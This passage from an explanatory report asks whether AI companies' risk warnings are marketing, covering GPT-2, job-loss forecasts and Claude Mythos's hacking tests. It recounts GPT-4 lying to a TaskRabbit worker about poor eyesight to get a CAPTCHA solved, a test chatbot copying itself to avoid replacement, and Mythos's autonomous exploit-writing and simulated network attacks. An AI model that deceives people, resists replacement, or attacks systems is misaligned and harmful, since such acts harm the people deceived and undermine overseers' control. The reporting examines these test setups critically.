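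Reactance also doesn't fit most AI warnings, because an executive who says that AI might kill everyone isn't forbidding anybody to use a chatbot. Commodity theory fits better when a company withholds a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or sells it only to selected customers. Scarcity could then make the model more desirable even if nobody found it frightening.

### Admitting a weakness

Parmy Olson's argument that a company becomes more persuasive by admitting a weakness has more experimental support, but only under certain conditions. In *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) asked 141 people how interested they were in buying a pair of hiking boots. Everyone read the same five facts about the boots, except that half read that they came in many colors and half read that they came in only two, a minor drawback. The drawback raised interest from 3.29 to 4.26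 on a seven-point scale among people whom the researchers had distracted, but lowered it from 4.24 to 3.36 among people who were paying attention.

Ein-Gar and colleagues think the minor flaw made distracted readers look again at the good points they had already noticed. The effect depends on the flaw being trivial and coming after something positive. A risk of human extinction isn't trivial, and a fund manager deciding whether to invest a billion dollars presumably isn't distracted.

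*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) is a closer parallel, since Quanta Magazine compared AI companies' safety documents to the side-effect warnings on medicines. In two of the paper's four experiments, people in Israel saw an advertisement for cigarettes or an artificial sweetener, with or without a health warning, and then said how many packs they wanted to buy.

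| Product and timing | Average packs ordered, with warning | Average packs ordered, without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Sweetener, offered straight after the advertisement | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Sweetener, offered two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |

In one experiment, warnings about side effects in advertisements put people off at first but increased sales after a delay. The proposed explanation is that the side effects seem less important over time, while the impression that the advertiser was honest remains. In another experiment, men who had seen an advertisement for a hair-loss medicine two weeks earlier trusted it more if it had included a warning.

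This is the most favourable evidence for the marketing argument in the psychological literature, and it would explain how a frightening announcement could help a company months later. But the samples were very small. The cigarette experiment had 71 people in four groups, and their orders varied so widely that a few heavy buyers could account for much of the difference. The warnings also appeared in advertisements that promised a benefit, while most AI warnings reach people through speeches, interviews and news reports. Steinhart and colleagues showed the cigarette advertisement to 23 marketing professors, who mostly expected opinions of the product to get worse with time. Since these professionals mostly didn't foresee the effect, it is a little harder to believe that AI executives have been deliberately exploiting it.

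Outside consumer advertising, messages that raise an objection and answer it tend to be more persuasive than one-sided messages, but those that leave the objection unanswered tend to be less persuasive. "AI is dangerous, and we are the company that takes the danger seriously" at least includes an answer, while "AI may kill everyone, and nobody has a plan", which is roughly what Evan Hubinger said about Anthropic, does not.

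### Warnings on a chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on an AI product itself. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take the user's side. Some people saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second said that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

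The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of using it again, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and researchers usually consider 0.2 small.) The chatbot's flattery influenced people just as much with the warning as without it, so a warning can hurt a product's reputation without protecting its users.

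These results count against the idea that any warning makes AI more attractive. However, Ibrahim and colleagues warned people about a fault. The marketing argument is about warnings that a product is too powerful, which might make it more attractive. The researchers also questioned people straight after the conversation, when the advertising experiments suggest that warnings would put people off.

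### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A search found no experiment that measures whether warning people about AI's dangers makes them think it is better at useful work, pay more for it or invest more in it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes fairly close. It surveyed people before and after they read briefing packets that described AI in either more or less humanlike terms. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, but not buying or investing.

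Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give every participant the same description of a new AI model, along with one of four randomly assigned texts: a warning from the company that the model could be catastrophically dangerous, the same warning from a scientist with no connection to the company, an ordinary advertisement, or a neutral paragraph. Participants would then estimate how well the model would do a list of office tasks. They would also name the most they would pay for a subscription, and would get it at a randomly drawn price only if that price was no higher than their maximum, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. Other participants could divide real money among shares in the company, a rival and an unrelated business.

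If the company's warning works as marketing, people who see it should offer a higher price than the neutral group. If the scientist's warning raised the price just as much, the cause would be belief in the technology's power. If only the company's warning raised it, the more likely cause would be that the company looked responsible. People who call the warnings marketing disagree about who the intended buyers are, so the experiment should include managers who choose software and professional investors as well as the general public. It should also repeat the questions after several weeks, and test warnings about hacking and job losses separately from warnings about extinction.

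The samples would have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people for each version of their chatbot to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Recruiting that many professional investors for each of four texts would be the main expense.

### Before and after a Harvard talk

Longer exposure to a warning can change what people believe about the danger. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that the audience took at the start and end of the event.

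The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50 per cent to 70. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9. Of the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

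The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and even before the talk its median estimate was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. There was no comparison group at a different talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers. The survey is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, but it didn't measure whether anyone had become keener to use AI or buy shares in AI companies.

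### Polls and the growth in AI use

Kestin and Soares compare their results with two earlier polls that used the sentence from the May 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. At the talk, 93 per cent agreed beforehand and 96 per cent afterwards. The figures show how much agreement depends on who is asked. They can't show a trend, because each comes from a different kind of person.

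Repeating one survey is a better way to measure change. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after the boom that asked the same questions about seven uses of AI, including detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums. Acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven. The share of answers calling a use "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent, and the share calling it "definitely acceptable" fell from 13 to 10 per cent.

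Meanwhile, ChatGPT was gaining hundreds of millions of users. Neither this growth nor the fall in acceptance shows whether the warnings attracted or repelled customers, because other things were also influencing people. Over the same period, people tried chatbots, employers began to require them, and newspapers reported mistakes, fakes and layoffs as well as executives' warnings. Many people used ChatGPT because it was free and helped with their work, and would have done so even if no executive had mentioned extinction. People can also use a product every day and still object to an insurer using similar technology to set their premiums.

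Comparing companies doesn't help much either. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the extinction statement, yet Reddit users' opinions of the two companies moved in opposite directions. Pollsters could learn more by questioning the same people shortly before and after a prominent warning, but they would still have to separate the effect of the warning from that of the events behind it. Coxon's resignation, for example, came soon after the attack on Hugging Face.

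## Warnings that proved premature or remain unsettled: GPT-2, the GPT-4 CAPTCHA story and job losses

The warning sceptics cite most often dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, but even on familiar subjects only about half its attempts were good, and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

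### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the GPT-2 model. The applications it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other researchers to reproduce the model and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss what to do.

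The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from headlines such as the Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published the day after OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. The phrase does not appear in the announcement itself. OpenAI made a weaker claim, naming misuses that worried it and admitting that withholding the model might be a mistake.

OpenAI still bears some blame for the headlines. It demonstrated the full model to a few news outlets, but Matt Gardner, a language researcher, told The Next Web that he knew of no researchers who had seen it. He concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". The announcement also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute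 had also held back the larger versions of its own text generator, Grover.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four steps:

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | More risk than the small version, but many others could already build something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five other groups had replicated GPT-2 |
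| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Between releases, outside researchers tested the model. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72 per cent found them credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, according to OpenAI's August 2019 update. A person had first selected the better samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadism and two other ideologies.

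Detecting machine-written text was also hard. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full GPT-2 model's text, but considered that rate too low for the detector to be used on its own. If 10 articles in a batch of 1,000 are machine-written, a detector that misclassifies about 5 per cent of both human and machine text would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 human-written articles.

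These studies showed that misuse was possible, but by November 2019 OpenAI had found little sign of it beyond some talk about spam and phishing. The staged release probably doesn't explain how little misuse it found, because other groups had copies, and the version that anyone could download from August scored 6.72 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.91 for the full model. GPT-2 would most likely have done little harm if OpenAI had published all of it in February, so the sceptics were right about the model. OpenAI's prediction that misuse would become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable and coherent held up better.

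### What became of the feared harms

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways the company had not expected to be common. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of the model's answers because it feared long fake articles, but the cap made little difference to rule-breaking. The company came to think that short misleading posts might be the bigger danger.

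The 2019 list's warning about spam has since proved correct. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security firm Barracuda ran AI detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails, using messages from before ChatGPT to measure how often the detectors gave false alarms. They estimated that AI had written at least 51 per cent of the spam in April 2025 and about 14 per cent of the emails in which a fraudster poses as a business contact. But *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that attackers mostly used AI to correct their spelling and grammar and to test different versions of a message, while their tricks stayed the same. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, said it wasn't something to panic over "yet". The 51 per cent figure doesn't show that people received more spam or lost more money to it.

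Machine-written text has spread well beyond email. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5 per cent on the sites that other sites link to least and 11.6 per cent on the best-connected ones. Most of this isn't the harm that OpenAI warned about, and the estimate includes harmless uses, such as a hairdresser tidying up a home page with a chatbot, as well as fake newspapers.

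Fake newspapers do exist, though. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, counted more than 3,000 "AI content farms", sites that mass-produce often inaccurate articles for advertising revenue or propaganda. The company published the count while launching a service to detect such sites, so it has a commercial interest in the number. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) studied the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516, which spread invented or slanted stories largely through a network of news-style websites.

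Whether AI makes propaganda more effective is less clear. In a February 2026 report on the scams and influence operations it had caught, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It concluded that other factors probably mattered more than the use of AI. OpenAI has a reason to play down its product's role, but comparing posts from the same batch is a sensible way to test the effect of AI.

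The harms on the 2019 list did arrive, but with later models, and more through volume than persuasiveness. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) quotes an essay by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark thought that well-founded warnings about AI eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. By 2024 anyone could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $20.

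### OpenAI's second thoughts

In March 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as a product of outdated thinking. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it practised by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now expects gradual progress and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. An earlier version of the passage, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the old caution "disproportionate".

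Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected publicly, saying that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, the method it now recommends. Brundage accepted that publishing everything at once would probably have been fine, but argued that nobody could have known this beforehand. The 2019 documents support him, since they discuss fake news, spam and replication by others but not a sudden leap.

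Nolan also reports that Gary Marcus thought the 2025 post felt like "marketing" and called it a way to hype human-level AI. Critics had said the same in 2019 about the decision to hold GPT-2 back. Since critics have called both the company's caution and its later regret for that caution marketing, the charge doesn't show whether the caution was sensible.

### The GPT-4 CAPTCHA story

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, often made of distorted letters, that websites use to keep out automated programs. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that GPT-4 had got past one by hiring a person and lying to them. He repeated the story in the *New York Times* as proof that AI can already manipulate people. Quanta Magazine compared his account with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test.

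| Part of the story | Harari's version | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a person | GPT-4 went to TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, by itself | They told it to hire a human and said it already had a TaskRabbit account |
| Identity and money | Not mentioned | They gave it the name Mary Brown and a credit card |
| Talking to the worker | GPT-4 did it | They dealt with the worker on its behalf |
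| Keeping to the task | Not mentioned | When it lost the thread, they reminded it that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs |
| The excuse | GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight | GPT-4 made this up |

The lie is the only part of Harari's version that is fully accurate. Quanta explains it as a likely continuation of the text, because the internet has many complaints about these puzzles from people with poor eyesight. That may well be how GPT-4 produced the lie, but the worker was still deceived. GPT-4's system card adds that when the testers asked the model to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The test showed that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie in pursuit of a goal that people had set, but it did not show the model forming a plan of its own.

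Harari's telling was close to OpenAI's, because the system card left out the prompts and the human help. That omission is the best evidence that the story was marketing. But the same system card reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help, which counts against the idea that OpenAI published it to frighten people. Readers repeated the anecdote but ignored this finding. Quanta also corrected its own account of how the testers had helped on 14 April 2026.

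A similar thing happened to a story that Geoffrey Hinton told at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. In the story, a chatbot learned that its operators were going to replace it and copied itself to another server. Hinton concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, show that the testers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost". They then gave it a company email saying it would be shut down because the company had dropped that aim. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself.

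Hinton told Quanta that the remarks came from a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. He also defended the idea behind them, instrumental convergence, according to which a capable system will try to survive no matter what goal people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave this way, since someone sent to fetch coffee doesn't start hoarding resources to make sure they get it.

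The experiment can't settle that argument, because the testers supplied both the overriding goal and the means. But users can also write reckless instructions, and the experiment is evidence of what happens when they do. Mitchell thinks that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic things "even if they're just role-playing".

### Job losses

Warnings about job losses are easier to test than warnings about manipulation if they include a date and a number. In 2024 The Irish Times' *Using fear to sell AI is a bad idea* observed that accountants, designers, software engineers and interpreters were all still in work, and that the early warnings were "starting to sound like a weird form of marketing". The column accepted that much of the worry was genuine. It cited an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.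 The estimate had no deadline, so the continued employment of accountants in 2024 couldn't refute it.

More recent forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. That five-year period ends in May 2030. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest.

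Amodei's forecast is about jobs, and official statistics will show whether they have gone, while Suleyman's is about tasks, which software might be able to do long before employers dismiss anyone. If lawyers still have jobs in September 2027, that won't prove Suleyman wrong, but if they still have to draft most documents themselves because software can't, that will be good evidence against his forecast. Amodei also said "could", so even if few jobs have gone by 2030, people could still disagree about how likely he meant the losses were.

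The best early evidence on job losses comes from a study of payroll records covering millions of Americans, published in August 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The researchers allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, but they could not rule out every other cause, such as the end of a hiring boom in software.

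In March 2026 two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but some signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those jobs. Their conclusion was milder than their chief executive's forecast, so Anthropic's research did not simply match its publicity.

Both studies are consistent with a slowdown in hiring beginners, the group Amodei named, though neither shows losses close to half of entry-level jobs. The sceptics are right that mass unemployment had not appeared in these figures, but a 13 per cent relative fall in under three years is too large for his warning to be dismissed as marketing.

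In its 2022 review of GPT-3, OpenAI reported large productivity gains in copywriting and summarising, which sometimes displaced workers and sometimes created jobs. It acknowledged that it did not understand the net effect well. This more modest assessment has held up better than forecasts of mass unemployment.

### The crying-wolf argument

People who remember GPT-2 often argue, as the security researcher Joshua Saxe does, that each harmless release should make the next warning less credible. The journalist Kevin Roose said at a *New York Times* conference in 2024 that people discount the predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Marcus, who wants much more work on AI safety, blames the people who give the warnings. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that by overselling language models they gave AI companies free publicity, persuaded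 the US government that it had to have the technology, and may leave nobody listening when human-level AI does arrive.

The argument is sound up to a point, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. A reliable warner's predictions of disaster come true half the time, and an alarmist's come true one time in twenty. After three warnings and no disasters, the listener should lower the probability that the warner is reliable from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent.

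Now suppose the warner claims only a 10 per cent chance of disaster each time. If the warner is reliable, that figure is correct, and if the warner is an alarmist, the true chance is 1 per cent. After three quiet outcomes, the listener's confidence that the warner is reliable should fall only from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent. People who warn of a small chance of something terrible will nearly always seem to have raised a false alarm, whether or not they were right, so they are hard to discredit or vindicate.

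OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was closer to the cautious kind. The 2023 statement about extinction also gave no date. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a range that runs to 2043. The release of a new chatbot that kills nobody therefore doesn't count as a failed prediction. But a warning with no date can never be proved wrong, and sceptics have good reason to give little credit to anyone who won't say what would change their mind.

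Some precautions have proved premature even though they guarded against a possibility and made no false prediction. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict duties for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations, arguing that such models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and its largest version probably exceeded the lower threshold, which fell among models that turned out to be fairly harmless. Clark, who had once favoured regulating the training of large models, warned in the 2024 essay that governments rarely hand back powers once they have them, so a premature rule can stay in force after the reason for it proves mistaken.

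Another reply to the crying-wolf argument is that precautions can prevent the harm, making the warning look foolish. Programmers spent years before 2000 correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and afterwards many people remembered the "millennium bug" as a false alarm. This reply is convincing only if there is evidence that somebody took effective precautions. There is some for GPT-3, since OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of misusers, but very little for GPT-2, because the model was easy to copy.

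The sceptics' argument is weakest when a new system differs in kind from earlier ones. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that learning from each release works best when releases are frequent and the changes small, and he doubted that OpenAI's next systems would differ so little from the last. OpenAI conceded in a 2025 post that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent it, because they could not learn from the mistake afterwards.

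One can doubt MIRI's estimate of the danger and still accept Trager's point. Seven years of safe use show that GPT-2 is safe and are fair evidence about other programs that only write text, but they are very little evidence about AI agents that can run software and reach other companies' computers.

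## Warnings about AI hacking: Claude Mythos and the attacks of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its newest model to the general public because the model was so good at hacking. The announcement resembled the one about GPT-2, but outsiders could check much of this warning because Anthropic said the model had already found flaws in widely used software. A wave of attacks later that year gave some indication of whether the danger was serious. The warning has been the most direct test so far of the argument that AI risk warnings are marketing.

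### What Anthropic claimed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* and wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic said that many were critical, that every major operating system and web browser had some, and that the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

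The announcement described three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that someone with an ordinary account could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

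Anthropic kept the details of most of the others secret until somebody could fix them. For many, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document and identifies it like a fingerprint. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the document in April.

The warning was about two separate skills. One is finding a flaw in software, and the other is writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the second skill worried Anthropic most, because the model could turn flaws into small exploits and join them into a complete attack. They called this a main reason for the restricted release.

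The restriction still allowed some sales. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use the model to secure their own systems, and so could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic said it wanted to sell models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards that could block dangerous requests.

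This arrangement brought Anthropic publicity and some very rich customers, but it also postponed sales to everyone else. A company that believed its warning and one that wanted to sell to big businesses would probably have acted in much the same way, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of motive.

### The dismissals

Yann LeCun wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," according to Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's*. This was not quite the argument that the warnings were marketing, since self-delusion isn't lying. LeCun was replying to a post in which Aisle, an AI security company, claimed that smaller and cheaper models could repeat much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased.

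The computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest case for doubt in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, a response to a *New York Times* column by Thomas Friedman. Friedman had written that superintelligent AI was arriving early and might let any criminal hack any major infrastructure. Newport pointed out that Mythos's hacking skill wasn't new. Researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of the known flaws they gave it, and Anthropic had already credited its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 zero-days. He also cited a security researcher who observed that Mythos's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with some common protections switched off.

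Newport was right that AI models' hacking skill had been growing for years, which many readers of Friedman's column had missed. His argument about a security benchmark is weaker. He described a rise from 66.6 to 83.1 per cent as solid incremental progress, but the failure rate had roughly halved, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent. The test was also nearly too easy for the best models by then, so it couldn't have shown a very large improvement.

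He also relied on Aisle's experiment, in which all eight small models tested spotted a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in FreeBSD, another operating system. One of his readers replied in the comments that Aisle had shown each model the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for. Aisle itself described the results as an upper limit on what the models could do alone. The experiment shows that small models can recognise a flaw when they are shown the code that contains it. This is useful to know because a person or another program might select that code for them, but Mythos Preview had to search whole programs, which is a different achievement.

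The most quoted objection, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, was that Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 reports that human experts had checked. Anthropic extrapolated from these to the flaws that nobody had checked. According to the software company WaveSpeedAI, the experts gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of the checked reports, and a rating within one level of the model's in 98 per cent.

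If Anthropic had picked the 198 reports at random, the 89 per cent would be accurate to within about four or five percentage points, however many thousands of flaws there were. But the reports may not have been typical, since a company might send its most convincing ones for checking first. Tom's Hardware had a stronger case with the FFmpeg example, because Anthropic's own technical analysis said that this flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. The example was still a fair illustration of how well the model searched, but a reader of the announcement could easily have taken the flaw for a serious danger.

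Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". In early April he had told an interviewer that a world-shaking cyberattack within the next year was "totally possible", according to The News International's *World-shaking cyberattack could hit in 2026, Sam Altman issues dire warning*. OpenAI then restricted a security tool of its own, and Tom's Hardware had noted within days of the Mythos announcement that OpenAI was planning a limited release. OpenAI may have shared the worry, or it may have seen that a restricted release attracts attention. Either way, Altman's remark is poor evidence about Mythos.

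### The British government's tests

Newport had advised readers to disregard AI companies' claims until somebody independent checked them. The first check took about a week. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had early access to Mythos Preview and had been running the same kinds of tests on AI models since 2023, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, so it could compare the new model with older ones.

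Some tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On easier challenges it was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* Someone who looked only at single tasks could reasonably have agreed with Newport that this was steady progress.

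The difference was bigger in a simulated attack on a company's network, which the institute named "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best.

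The simulated network was an easy target in some respects. Nobody was defending it, it lacked security software that real companies often have, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended businesses once it was inside their networks, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial equipment.

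In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) thought the results supported Anthropic's claims. He cited Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more computing the testers paid for. If that continues, defenders will have to spend more searching their own software for flaws than attackers do.

In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, presented this as an improvement in the model within a month. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early one used inside Anthropic and a stronger one that the partners received on 7 April, and that some testers had used the early one. The May result is therefore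 better evidence of what Anthropic released in April than of how fast the model improved afterwards.

### How soon other models caught up

Other companies were not far behind. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that by May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. The institute couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

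Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. By this measure, Mythos Preview was a large jump in writing exploits, and a leading model that followed the trend would have reached the same level around November 2026.

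In late June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that models anyone could download were making the dispute irrelevant. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes their view that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". The agencies don't sell AI models, though security agencies do compete for budgets.

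Both sides can use this evidence. If rivals and free models matched Mythos Preview so quickly, it was less extraordinary than the coverage suggested. But Anthropic had warned in April that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and gave this as the reason for a head start.

### Checking the thousands

Anthropic largely answered Tom's Hardware in an update on 22 May. It had used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and six independent security firms did nearly all the checking.

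| Flaws in open-source projects, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of the checked ones, real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of the checked ones, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

About six weeks after the announcement, people had confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws, and applying the same rate to the rest would give nearly 3,900. These figures support the claim of thousands, although it was an extrapolation when Anthropic made it. The model's severity ratings were less reliable. Of the flaws it had called high or critical, 9 per cent weren't real and another 28 per cent were real but less serious. The 89 per cent agreement in April had suggested much greater accuracy, though it doesn't measure quite the same thing.

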